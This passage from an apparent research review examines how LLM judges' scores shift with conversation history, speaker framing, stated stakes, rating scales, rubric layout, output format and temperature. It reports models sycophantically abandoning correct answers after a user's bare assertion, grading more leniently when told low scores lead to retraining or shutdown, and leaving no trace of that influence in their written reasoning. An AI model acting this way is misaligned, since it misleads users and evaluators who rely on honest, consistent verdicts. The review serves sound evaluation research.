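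Some of those changes might be reasonable responses to a good argument. Kim and Khashabi (2025) separated the effect of the argument from that of the conversation in *Challenging the Evaluator* by presenting the same counterargument in two ways. After answering multiple-choice questions, the models saw a rival answer with its full reasoning, either in a follow-up message from the user or side by side with their own answer in a new request that asked which was more accurate. All eight models except GPT-4o mini accepted the rival answer more often when it came in the user's follow-up message. GPT-4.1 accepted it in 36.2% of cases in the follow-up version and 26.5% in the side-by-side version, and Llama 4 Maverick in 65.1% and 40.6%.

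On average, the models switched answers in 84.5% of cases when the user merely wrote that the answer "should be" a different letter, but in only 56.1% when the user supplied full reasoning. Even when their first answer was right, they abandoned it 75.7% of the time after the bare assertion. Kim and Khashabi used questions with definite answers, whereas an essay mark usually leaves more room for disagreement. A student who writes "this should be a 7" may therefore have more success than the complaint deserves.

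There is less evidence from actual grade disputes. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025) reports that a significant proportion of student appeals against AI-assigned grades led to revisions, and interprets this as a sign of possible inconsistencies in the original grading. If the system that hears the appeals is itself a language model, the high rate of successful appeals could also mean that it changes grades too readily when challenged. Researchers could test this by submitting appeals that argue for a lower mark or give no reason, and counting how many succeed.

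### Why history can raise one score and lower another

"History" covers several different things, so the experiments can find effects in opposite directions without conflicting. Suppose that a judge in a fresh context gives the pupil's half-right answer about why summers are warm 5 out of 10. If the same chat already contains a dozen answers that attribute the seasons to the wind, this one may look good by comparison and receive a 6. If the chat contains an earlier version of the same answer with a mark of 3, the judge may give it a 4. The mark may go up if the pupil protests that the answer deserves a 7, or down if the teacher mentions that a colleague would have given it a 3. A memory that describes the pupil as anxious about science could also make the judge somewhat more lenient. No experiment has tested all of these on the same essays, but each resembles a condition that changed verdicts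 in at least one of the studies.

The direction also depends on the judge. An old failing score lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's average by 0.7 points but barely lowered Llama 3.3 70B's. Memory profiles made Gemini 2.5 Pro much more agreeable but had no clear effect on GPT 5.1. A correction for one combination of judge and history could make the scores from another less accurate.

The setting effect is an average, so opposite shifts like these can cancel out. If a run of weak work raised the marks by half a point in half of a school's chats, and earlier failing scores lowered them by half a point in the other half, the estimated effect would be zero. To detect the shifts, the school would have to keep the chats and group the essays by what came before them.

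## Experiments on how the scoring request is framed

Even in a fresh context, people and scripts tend to ask for scores differently. A student in a chat window might write "is my essay good?", while a script sends a rubric and a text and asks for a number. Several experiments keep the content the same and change only the framing. Researchers ran nearly all of them through APIs or on their own machines, and many recorded yes/no verdicts instead of scores. These experiments are relevant to whether hints of a human reader change a score, but they don't measure the difference between a chat product and an API.

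### "Is this statement correct?" and "Is this speaker correct?"

Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025), in *From Fact to Judgment*, introduced the Conversational Judgment Task. They paired each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, with a correct and an incorrect answer. In the factual version, the model read that the correct answer to the question was, for example, "No, humans did not land on the moon in 1969", and judged whether this statement was correct. In the conversational version, Speaker 1 asked the question, Speaker 2 gave the same answer, and the model judged whether Speaker 2 was correct.

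The table shows how often each model accepted a claim. For false claims, this is 100% minus the reported accuracy.

| Model | True claim, as statement | True claim, from speaker | False claim, as statement | False claim, from speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.2% | 75.1% | 19.7% | 32.7% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 56.6% | 75.4% | 9.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
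| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.0% | 37.0% | 20.3% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.3% | 25.7% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

The first three models became more lenient when a speaker made the claim, accepting more true claims and more false ones. Most of this change doesn't show in their average accuracy. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose only from 70.2% to 71.2%, because its losses on false claims almost cancelled its gains on true ones. Llama 3.1 8B became slightly stricter, but only the first three models' changes were statistically significant.

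The researchers also told the models that their correct answers were wrong. Accuracy fell substantially in both versions, and for Llama 3.1 8B it dropped to 0.1% on true statements. The conversational version made some models more likely to abandon a correct answer and others less likely.

### Deference that depends on the subject

Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues (2026), in *DialDefer*, repeated the comparison with four models on nine benchmarks, including science, mathematics and personal advice. They added 280 real conversations from the Reddit forum "Am I Overreacting?" (r/AIO), where people post an exchange and ask whether their reaction was reasonable. To summarise the shift, they defined a deference score:

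deference score = change in accuracy on correct speakers − change in accuracy on incorrect speakers

Both changes are measured from the statement version to the speaker version. For GPT-4o mini on TruthfulQA, the earlier figures give a score of 14.9 − (−13.0) = 27.9. If true and false claims are equally common, the acceptance rate rises by half the score, so GPT-4o mini accepted about 14 more claims in every 100 when they came from a speaker. A negative score means the model was less likely to accept claims when they came from a speaker.

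| Model | Average of nine benchmarks | Graduate-level science | r/AIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −7.6 | −53 | +57.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | +6.5 | −3 | +31.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +23.1 | +27 | +86.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +29.9 | +33 | +68.6 |

GPT-4o was much harsher on speakers who answered science questions and much more lenient on those in personal conflicts. Its score averaged −1.1 over all ten sets, so from the average alone it would look as if the framing had no effect. The same judge might therefore react differently to "is my physics answer right?" and "is my personal essay convincing?"

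However, the two versions of the benchmark questions differ slightly in meaning, because calling something "the correct answer" is a stronger claim than giving it as an answer. On the question of what archaeologists spend most of their time doing, GPT-4o mini rejected "digging" as the correct answer because it was overly simplistic, but accepted it from Speaker 2 because digging is a primary activity. Both verdicts are defensible, so some of the apparent deference may be a sensible response to a looser question, especially for advice, where several answers can be good.

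This objection does not apply to r/AIO, where the shifts were largest. There the model judged a claim such as "Speaker 1 is overreacting", presented either as a bare statement or as something Speaker 2 had said. The researchers replaced first-person pronouns with speaker labels, so the model had no obvious user to please. The test's weakness is its answer key, because Reddit users voted on whether the person who posted was overreacting and the researchers reversed that vote to label the other person, although sometimes both people are overreacting.

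Another experiment changed only the speaker's label in the dialogue. With GPT-4o mini on TruthfulQA, the deference score was 28.0 for "Speaker 2", 29.5 for "User" and 11.8 for "LLM". Changing names to suggest a different gender or ethnicity made much less difference. Rabbani and colleagues suggest that models treat disagreeing with a human as worse than disagreeing with an AI. If so, a judge could grade more leniently when a teacher mentions a pupil than when a script labels the same text as model output, but this experiment covered only one judge.

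### Remedies for deference

The researchers tested four remedies on Qwen2.5 7B, the most deferential of the four models on the benchmarks. Telling the model to be honest reduced its average deference score on the benchmarks to 10.4, and calling the speakers AI agents reduced it to 23.5. Fine-tuning the model on examples of consistent verdicts reduced the score to 9.7 and raised accuracy by 22 points, while training it to prefer consistent verdicts reduced the score to 23.8. The paper compares these results with a starting score of 33.8, which matches the model's average for all ten sets. Elsewhere, the paper gives an average of 29.9 for the nine benchmarks alone, so the reductions were probably about four points smaller than reported.

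None of the remedies worked everywhere. The honesty instruction and the fine-tuning each made the model too sceptical on three benchmarks. On r/AIO, both trained models simply agreed with almost everyone. The honesty instruction left an average score of 15.9 over all ten sets, from which its score on r/AIO can be worked out:

10 × 15.9 − 9 × 10.4 = 65.4

That is barely below the original 68.6. An instruction that looked effective on short questions and answers did almost nothing for real quarrels.

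The researchers also applied each remedy only to the speaker version and compared the results with the original ones for statements. An instruction that made the model stricter about everything would therefore appear to remove deference, even if the gap between the two versions stayed the same. Kapetanovic and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their warning about old scores both with and without an old score shown.

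*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) also found mixed results from direct instructions. The questions came with a hint about the answer, such as "It is probably not the case." Telling the model not to be sycophantic and to ignore the user's premise reduced the hint's effect on Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus but didn't remove it. For some other models, the instruction made the effect larger.

### Whether the work belongs to the user

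A claim from "Speaker 2" still belongs to a third party, whereas many chat users ask about their own work. The benchmark Syco-bench tests how much more a model favours an idea when the prompt attributes it to the user instead of someone else. It runs this test through the API, both with and without the system prompt from the provider's web interface.

Syco-bench reports substantial differences between models but generally weak relationships between its four tests, one of which measures whether a model sides with the user against a friend. A model that takes the user's side in an argument may therefore not overrate the user's ideas. In audits of personal quarrels, most chat products were more agreeable than their API versions, but the Syco-bench results weaken the inference that those products would also grade a user's essay more generously. The weak relationships could also mean, as Syco-bench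 acknowledges, that some of the tests don't measure sycophancy well.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier work in which models agreed more with opinions stated in the first person than in the third person. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites another study in which agreement rose as users went from asking a question to making a statement to expressing a firm conviction. But the same paper also cites an experiment in which models were asked whether they agreed with a proposed classification and were biased towards "no". A chat user who writes "I think this deserves an A, do you agree?" may therefore not get a higher mark from every judge.

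The role assigned to the judge can also matter. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged whether arguments were persuasive, either in the first person or as outside observers. All eight were harder to persuade as observers. They missed more of the arguments that had persuaded people, but were also less likely to call an unsuccessful argument persuasive.

Larger experiments have attributed texts to different authors, none of whom was the user. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models assess 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics, producing 192,000 assessments. They varied whether the prompt named a source and who it was. The University of Zurich's summary, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, reports that the models generally trusted human authors more than other AIs but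 were strongly biased against Chinese authorship. An author's identity can therefore lower a score as well as raise it.

Chat users also ask a model to assess text it wrote for them earlier. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave 40 model versions the same answers, attributed either to the model itself or to another assistant. The models rated "their own" answers 0.105 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7, less than 2% of the scale's range. In a separate test, 34 versions corrected every wrong answer regardless of its label. An authorship label alone would therefore add very little to a typical judge's score.

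None of these experiments reports how much an essay's mark changes when it is presented as "my essay" rather than as a stranger's. That comparison would be closer to ordinary chat grading than any of these experiments.

### Telling the judge what depends on its verdict

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of telling judges what is at stake for the AI model being judged, much as a student might add "I need a good mark to keep my scholarship". Three judges, Qwen2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, each labelled 1,520 replies "safe" or "unsafe". The replies were to both harmful requests and ordinary questions, and ranged from plainly safe to openly dangerous.

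The baseline system prompt was "You are a helpful AI assistant." Three other versions added a note about the consequences of the evaluation. Models with low scores would be retrained in one version and permanently shut down in another. In the third, models with high scores would reach millions of users. With three judges and four prompts, the experiment produced 18,240 judgments.

Gupta and colleagues report that the notes reduced "unsafe" verdicts by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the note. The largest drop they highlight, 9.8 points, came from DeepSeek-R1, which labelled 33.1% of the subtly harmful replies to one benchmark unsafe with the baseline prompt and 23.3% with the note about deployment to millions of users. The researchers had expected that note to make judges more careful.

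The detailed results in the appendix show an effect in the same direction but imply a smaller average. On the two benchmarks that the reported averages are meant to cover, the reductions range from 0.3 to 2.6 points across the nine combinations of judge and note, with a mean of about 1.6. A further breakdown by benchmark and type of reply shows softer verdicts in 46 of 72 cases, stricter verdicts in 16 and no change in 10. On the third benchmark, which consists of ordinary questions, DeepSeek-V3 became 12.5 points more lenient towards flawed answers in one condition and 11.3 points stricter towards refusals in another.

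It is also unclear whether the stakes themselves caused the shift. Threats and rewards both tended to make the judges more lenient, and all three notes began with the words "IMPORTANT CONTEXT". The experiment had no note of similar length that left out the stakes, such as one about the date of the evaluation, so any extra text marked as important might have had a similar effect. Each judge scored each reply only once per prompt, and DeepSeek-R1 ran at a temperature of 0.6, so run-to-run variation could account for part of its largest shifts.

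The researchers searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences, using terms such as "retrain", "shut down" and "consequence". They found none in 4,560 judgments. If this is right, a judge's explanation may show no trace of a framing that changed the verdict. But the search covered only one judge and could miss a paraphrase. It also may not have worked as intended, because a word like "consequence" might well appear by chance in reasoning about dangerous chemicals, which makes zero matches surprising.

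### Separating a better answer from a kinder judge

Suppose a student shares a draft in a chat, pastes in friends' comments, revises the draft and asks for a new mark. The mark could rise because the draft improved or because the comments influenced the judge. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, separated these two effects for answers written by language models.

Four small models answered 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. They then answered again after reading the views of six invented people, who were all right, all wrong or evenly divided. Judges rated each revised answer twice on a scale of 1 to 5, once seeing only the question and answer (the blind condition) and once also seeing the six people's views (the informed condition). Since the answer was the same in both conditions, any systematic difference between the ratings had to come from the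 judge.

Other people's views changed the model's answers. On TruthfulQA, a classifier estimated the probability that an answer supported a particular wrong claim. The average was 14.2% when the model answered again without those views, 32.6% when everyone supported the wrong claim and 9.0% when everyone was right.

To measure the effect on judges, the researchers used a statistical model in which the tendency to give a high rating is

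α(θ − β) + γd

θ is the quality of the answer, β is the judge's severity and α is how sharply the judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones. The term γd applies only when the judge sees the six views. d is 1 if they are all right, 0 if they are divided and −1 if they are all wrong, so a positive γ means that correct views raise the rating and wrong ones lower it.

On TruthfulQA, γ was 0.64 for Mistral 7B and almost zero for Qwen2.5 7B. It was negative for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, which gave relatively lower ratings when the views were right and relatively higher ones when they were wrong. This doesn't necessarily mean that these four models opposed the six people, because the estimate of γ doesn't account for whether the answer agreed with those people.

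The formula also has no term for a shift that is the same whatever the six people say. If the mere presence of a discussion made a judge half a point stricter on everything, γ would not show it. The study shows that visible opinions can change a rating, but it doesn't estimate the uniform change in severity that would matter most for a setting effect.

In a separate check by Guerra and colleagues, four judges gave correct answers an average of 3.91 and wrong answers 2.32 when the request had no answer key. With the key, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. If a teacher pastes only the question into a chat while a script also sends the key, correct answers may score about a point lower in chat and wrong ones about 0.7 points higher, so the average over all pupils might hardly change.

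### Asking for a strict evaluator

Some requests state how severe the judge should be. Overton tested such an instruction in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a University of Idaho blog post, using explanations that four models had written for 400 sentiment judgements. The judge, GPT-OSS 120B, rated the explanations on nine criteria, each with five levels. Its original prompt already asked for very critical evaluations, and Overton added three reminders, beginning with "Act as an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator."

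The harsh prompt lowered scores by an average of 0.15 to 0.25 points across the nine criteria, depending on which model had written the explanations. Relevance stayed at or just below the maximum of 5, while coherence fell by 0.39 points for Command A's explanations and 1.23 for GPT-OSS's own. The four models' coherence scores were within 0.05 points of one another with the original prompt but up to 0.87 points apart with the harsh one, which left GPT-OSS with the lowest score.

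Overton welcomes the wider spread because it makes flaws easier to find. But there were no human ratings to show whether GPT-OSS's explanations were that much less coherent, so the instruction may have exposed a real weakness or led the judge to report one that wasn't there. The result is also evidence against the idea that a model always favours its own writing.

A stricter judge can be less accurate. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), the judges penalised partly correct reasoning more harshly than human graders did. Telling them to be liberal with partial credit brought their marks substantially closer to the human ones. Whether to ask a judge for severity or generosity therefore depends on how it scores without either instruction.

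In one small experiment with chat products, changing the tone of the request moved a score by 5.5 points out of 10. The machinist Corbinuw had Grok, ChatGPT and Claude assess a person from two long dialogues, using ten wordings of the request, each in its own clean session. Asked to grade one dialogue like a teacher, Grok gave it 9.5 and praised it as a purposeful intellectual expedition. Asked to be as critical as possible, it gave the same dialogue a 4 and criticised the person for having no real interest in technical details, although the dialogue contained a technical discussion of cosmology. A request for maximum criticism should lower a score somewhat. The experiment also used only two dialogues, Claude helped to extract the scores, and there were no matching API runs.

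### Safety judges that ignored irrelevant context

Some additions to a prompt have no visible effect. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges that labelled requests safe or unsafe. One set contained 194 English requests that mentioned recent slang or events, and another contained 779 texts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. The judges saw each request alone, with an explanation of its unfamiliar terms, or with an explanation from a different request.

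The irrelevant explanations caused no notable drop in F1, a measure that combines the share of unsafe requests a judge catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. In the multilingual set, the judges kept their original verdict on more than 70% of the texts after receiving an explanation, relevant or not. When the researchers changed the definition of "unsafe" so that more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, only about 5% did.

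These results may be consistent with the framing experiments. Individual verdicts can change while F1 stays the same, as GPT-4o mini's average accuracy did in the Conversational Judgment Task. A shift of two or three points in the rate of "unsafe" verdicts, like the average shifts reported in the stakes experiment, might also be too small to count as a notable drop.

The added text also differed in kind. An explanation of somebody else's slang gives the judge no reason to think better or worse of the request, whereas naming a speaker, stating a consequence or telling the judge to be harsh can suggest which verdict is appropriate. The finding that judges ignore irrelevant facts therefore doesn't imply that they would ignore "my daughter worked all weekend on this".

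The judge's certainty probably matters too. Alloula and colleagues found that verdicts changed more often on texts with rarer words, where the judges presumably had less prior knowledge. In the stakes experiment, the largest shifts on the safety benchmarks involved subtly harmful replies. Temkit similarly found that conversation history had the most effect on items where a model's answers were already inconsistent. An essay near a grade boundary is more like these cases than like an openly dangerous request.

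Judges' safety verdicts may also be unusually hard to change, because developers train models extensively to recognise harmful content. When Alloula and colleagues kept the revised rules but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2", the judges became more than twice as responsive to the rules. Models have probably had less training on the boundary between a B and an A, so the framing of a request could affect essay marks more than safety verdicts, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

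### The missing test of live chat against an automated pipeline

No published experiment appears to have kept the text and rubric the same and changed only whether the judge is told it is in a live conversation or an automated pipeline. Gupta and colleagues list structural cues in the prompt and the judge's awareness of its role as subjects for future work. Syco-bench's comparison with and without web-interface system prompts comes close, but those prompts change many instructions at once.

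The idea that judges score differently in chat because they infer a human reader therefore has only indirect support. A judge's verdict can change with the speaker, the author or the stakes, but it may not depend on whether a person or a program receives the reply. An evaluator could test this through the API by adding one sentence to an otherwise identical request. The sentence could tell the judge either that a person is waiting for the score in a chat window, or that a program will store the score and nobody will read the reply. A third version would need an equally long but irrelevant sentence, to separate the effect of the supposed reader from the effect of any added text.

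## Experiments on scales, output format and sampling

A teacher in a chat window might ask for a mark out of ten and receive two paragraphs of prose, generated at an unknown temperature. A script might send the same essay and request only a whole number, or a JSON object (a labelled format that programs can read), at temperature 0 if the model still allows it. Researchers have shown how far such choices can move a score when the judge and the text stay the same. They ran their experiments through APIs or with models on their own machines, not in chat products, so the results suggest possible causes of a gap between chat and API scores but don't measure it.

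### The same answers on thirteen scales

To isolate the effect of the scale, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on thirteen numerical scales at temperature 0. The prompt asked for one number between a stated minimum and maximum, with no explanation, and didn't describe what each score meant. The answers, which GPT-5-mini had also written, came from eight benchmarks. The researchers converted every score to a range from 0 to 100:

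converted score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The table gives the average converted scores on six of the scales for mathematics problems (MATH-500), two sets of user requests (Arena-Hard and WildBench) and writing tasks (WritingBench).

| Scale | MATH-500 | Arena-Hard | WildBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 86.5 | 97.4 | 85.3 | 89.9 |
| 0 to 10 | 86.8 | 93.3 | 81.9 | 84.5 |
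| 0 to 100 | 87.8 | 93.3 | 83.4 | 85.9 |
| −5 to 5 | 87.2 | 97.6 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 85.2 | 88.3 | 77.3 | 79.6 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 85.4 | 89.9 | 76.0 | 79.9 |

The largest shift from the five-point scale was 10.3 points, on WritingBench with a scale from 0.3 to 0.7. A more realistic change, marking out of 10 instead of 5, lowered the average by 5.4 points on WritingBench and 4.1 on Arena-Hard, but hardly changed mathematics scores. If a chat user asks for a mark out of 10 and an API script asks for one out of 5, a gap of this size could appear even if the choice between chat and API has no effect.

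These shifts may be smaller for weaker work. On the scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5-mini gave the top mark to 78.9% of the answers in six of the benchmarks, so most changes could only lower the average. Scores for mediocre essays could rise or fall, so the changes might partly cancel out.

The judge's tendency to choose certain numbers explains some of the largest changes. In a further test with a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a score of 7.0 58.5% of the time, more often than any other score. That looks close to the maximum but converts to only 80 out of 100. When the prompt told the judge to give a perfect answer the maximum score, the share of mathematics scores that differed by more than 10 points from those on the five-point scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because it is harder to say when an open-ended answer is perfect.

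The scale affected some judges far more than others. Kim and colleagues had seventeen judges score answers to science and mathematics questions from 0 to 5 and again from 0.74 to 1.48. The converted score moved by more than 10 points for 5.3% of answers with Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% with GPT-5.4 and 99.1% with Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models were generally steadier, but 94.0% of Llama 3.1 70B's scores still moved by more than 10 points.

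The effect of scale also depended on the language of the instructions. When GPT-5-mini scored English answers to Arena-Hard, 53.8% of its scores moved by more than 10 points between the same two scales if the instructions were in Korean, compared with 28.8% if they were in English. A teacher who writes to a chatbot in Korean may therefore see a larger effect of scale than a developer who uses an English template.

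Despite these shifts, eight models whose answers the researchers compared ranked in the same order on all six scales. Those rankings are based on averages over hundreds of answers, so two individual essays could still swap places between scales.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found smaller effects with ten mostly newer judges. The judges rated the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521 others, always replying in JSON. Changing only the scale moved the average by up to 0.93 points on a range from 1 to 7, but the typical change was 0.06 for sentiment and 0.19 for toxicity. Most of the effect on toxicity scores came from a scale of −3 to 3, on which judges overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points. When that scale was excluded, the average effect fell to 0.07. The researchers suggest that judges read 0 as "neutral"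 rather than as the midpoint. A 0 for a harmless sentence on that scale is equivalent to a 4 on the scale from 1 to 7.

Converting marks between scales can create a gap by itself. A mark of 4 converts to 80 out of 100 if the original scale runs from 0 to 5, but to 75 if it runs from 1 to 5. If a chat user asked only for a mark "out of five", an evaluator can't be sure which conversion is right.

A finer scale also adds less precision than it seems to. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 15,406 answers from 0 to 100. Each judge used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values, and between 74.7% and 99.6% of the scores were multiples of five. Two randomly chosen answers received the same score 10% to 14% of the time, as they would on a scale with seven to ten equally used levels. A small change in the judge's assessment may therefore leave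 the score unchanged or move it by five points.

Agreement with people doesn't clearly show which scale to use. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) names 0 to 5 as the best scale overall in its subtitle, but in one of its benchmarks agreement was highest on the 0 to 100 scale, at 0.928, compared with 0.905 on 0 to 5 and 0.878 on 0 to 10. Perfect agreement would be 1.

### Rubric order, labels and reference answers

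A chat user and a developer may also lay out the same rubric differently. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define scoring bias as a measurable shift in scores when the scoring prompt changes. They write the prompt as

P = (T, I, [A], R)

where T is the task description, I is the question and the response under evaluation, A is an optional reference answer with a score attached, and R is the rubric. The researchers kept I fixed and changed the other parts. They listed the rubric's five scores from highest to lowest or in random order, replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with letters or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer. Five judges scored about 5,400 responses at temperature 0.

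The table shows results for two judges on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses with human scores. "Changed" is the share of scores that differed from those with the ordinary prompt, and "agreement" is the rank correlation with the human scores.

| Rubric | GPT-4o changed | GPT-4o agreement | Qwen3 8B changed | Qwen3 8B agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 to 5 | – | 0.567 | – | 0.509 |
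| Highest score first | 23.6% | 0.584 | 46.2% | 0.522 |
| Random order | 22.6% | 0.595 | 34.9% | 0.483 |
| Letters | 18.2% | 0.563 | 30.5% | 0.484 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 0.575 | 33.0% | 0.481 |

Most changes were small. With the highest score first, GPT-4o's scores moved by an average of 0.29 points over all responses, or about 1.2 points for each score that changed. Some of those changes may be run-to-run variation, because the researchers relied on temperature 0 to make scores repeatable, and it doesn't always make them so.

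Changing the rubric raised GPT-4o's agreement with human scores in three of the four conditions. Random order produced its highest agreement in this table, although Li and colleagues advise against random order because it tends to harm accuracy. Agreement fell more for the smaller Qwen3 8B. On Vicuna Bench, where the reference scores came from GPT-4.1 instead of people, random order lowered Qwen3 8B's agreement from 0.664 to 0.514.

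Adding a reference answer had a larger effect. A reference with the full mark of 5 changed 35% to 49% of scores, depending on the judge and dataset, and generally brought scores closest to those given by humans. References marked from 1 to 4 pulled the scores from DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen judges towards those marks, much as an old score can anchor a new one.

The direction of these score changes matters more for a setting effect than their number. Reversing the rubric changed many individual scores but left the overall distribution broadly similar for most judges, whereas adding reference answers changed the distribution substantially. A judge could therefore score systematically higher or lower when a script includes a reference answer than when a chat user pastes only the essay.

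### Prose, JSON and unreadable replies

No published experiment appears to have asked the same judge for the same scores in prose and in JSON and compared the averages. The closest tests measure other effects. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) had eight models approve or deny requests and tested whether an emotional story swayed them more in free text than in JSON. The story lowered the approval rate by 0.8 percentage points in free text and 0.5 in JSON, a negligible difference. But this comparison would have looked the same if JSON had lowered the approval rate by 10 points both with and without the story.

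Other work suggests that the effect depends on the task. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite earlier experiments in which strict output formats tended to weaken open-ended reasoning but left classification unchanged or improved it. Marking an essay involves some of both. In a related test, *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that changing the prompt's format shifted a judge's alignment, the paper's measure of judge quality, by more than 5 percentage points, while repeated runs differed by about 0.6. With a different judge and answering model, the effect changed in size and, on hard queries, in direction.

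Format can also change an average score when a program can't read some of the replies. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably included the requested JSON, but only a few consistently returned JSON alone. *Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) reports that judges sometimes departed from the required layout, which led to miscalculated or invalid scores.

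*The Paradox of Robustness* reports usable decisions in 96% of cases with JSON output and in all cases with free text. Suppose a script fails to read 4% of API replies and records them as 0, while a teacher reading the same replies in a chat window would find the mark. If the true average is 7 out of 10, the script's recorded average is 0.96 × 7 = 6.72, which makes the API look 0.28 points harsher.

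### A score before or after its explanation

A language model writes its reply in order, so an explanation that follows a score can't influence it. The order of fields in a JSON object can therefore affect the score. One format in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), for example, puts the verdict before a brief justification. A chat reply might instead discuss an essay's strengths and weaknesses before giving a score.

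Experiments have produced different results on whether a judge should give its score before or after its explanation. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the scores from the judge, OLMo2 32B, agreed more with people's when the score came first. The researchers needed only the score, so putting it first also let them cut the reply from about 150 tokens (words or parts of words) to 10. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) found that a model trained to mark essays gave more stable scores when the score came first. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), however, judges became less consistent when prompted to give a verdict with no explanation.

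The results may differ because the experiments used different judges and measured different things. A judge can agree more closely with people on average while contradicting itself more often. None of these results shows whether scores rose or fell. The closest evidence is Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment with one summary, where step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4.1's average score in a fresh context by about 0.2 points out of 5.

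The order of the fields may matter less for models that reason before they write the visible reply. Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied reasoning effort when their ten judges checked 600 answers against an answer key. Switching from medium to low effort did not significantly change accuracy or leniency, which they defined as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. Checking an answer against a key takes little judgement, though, so effort could matter more for essays.

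More detailed instructions did make the judges stricter. Leniency fell from 81.3% with a minimal prompt to 52.4% with a long one that included principles and examples. With accuracy around 96.5%, each judge made only about 21 errors in 600 answers, so the number of wrong answers that passed fell from roughly 17 to 11. The number of correct answers that failed rose by about as much. The judges therefore passed about 2 fewer answers in every 100. For this reason, a judge given a short request in a chat could pass slightly more answers than one given a developer's long prompt.

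### How temperature changes repeated scores

For a judge that replies with a single digit, temperature changes the chance of each score. At temperature T, the chance is proportional to

p^(1/T)

where p is the chance at temperature 1. Suppose a judge would give an essay a 5 with a probability of 60% and a 6 with a probability of 40%. At temperature 0.5, these become about 69% and 31%. As the temperature approaches 0, the judge always gives a 5, so the expected score falls from 5.4 to 5.0. For a second essay with the probabilities reversed, it rises from 5.6 to 6.0. The average for the two essays stays at 5.5.

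Temperature can thus shift the expected score of each essay without making the judge more severe overall. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found a similar pattern with 125 Brazilian practice essays marked out of 1,000. Each of the eleven judges had an average score at temperature 0 within 9 points of its average at 0.7, while the most lenient and most severe judges in the main experiment differed by 219 points. Temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the judge.

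*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports the same pattern for a judge that scored 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of repeated scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1, but the average scores ranked the replies equally well at all three temperatures.

Such shifts cancel out only across a group of texts in which some scores rise and others fall, so they can't cancel out for a single text. Sampling could therefore account for part of the higher average score that Gemini 3 Pro gave Scarso and colleagues' contested statement in chat.

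The effect of temperature also varies by provider. Lau had five models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) score answers from a company's chatbot for relevance, accuracy and completeness, each from 0 to 1. Each model scored every answer ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 1. At temperature 1, Gemini sometimes gave the same answer a 0 in one run and a 1 in another. At temperature 0, its variation almost disappeared. The GPT models also became steadier at temperature 0, but the Claude models improved little, and Haiku's completeness scores varied slightly more. Average scores were broadly the same at both temperatures for all five models.

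Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured how closely each of three open-weight judges agreed with itself across three identical runs with sampling on. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement; researchers often treat 0.8 as good. When the judges decided whether summaries were faithful to their articles, alpha ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 to 0.79 for Qwen3. When they chose the better of two conversations, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, and even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

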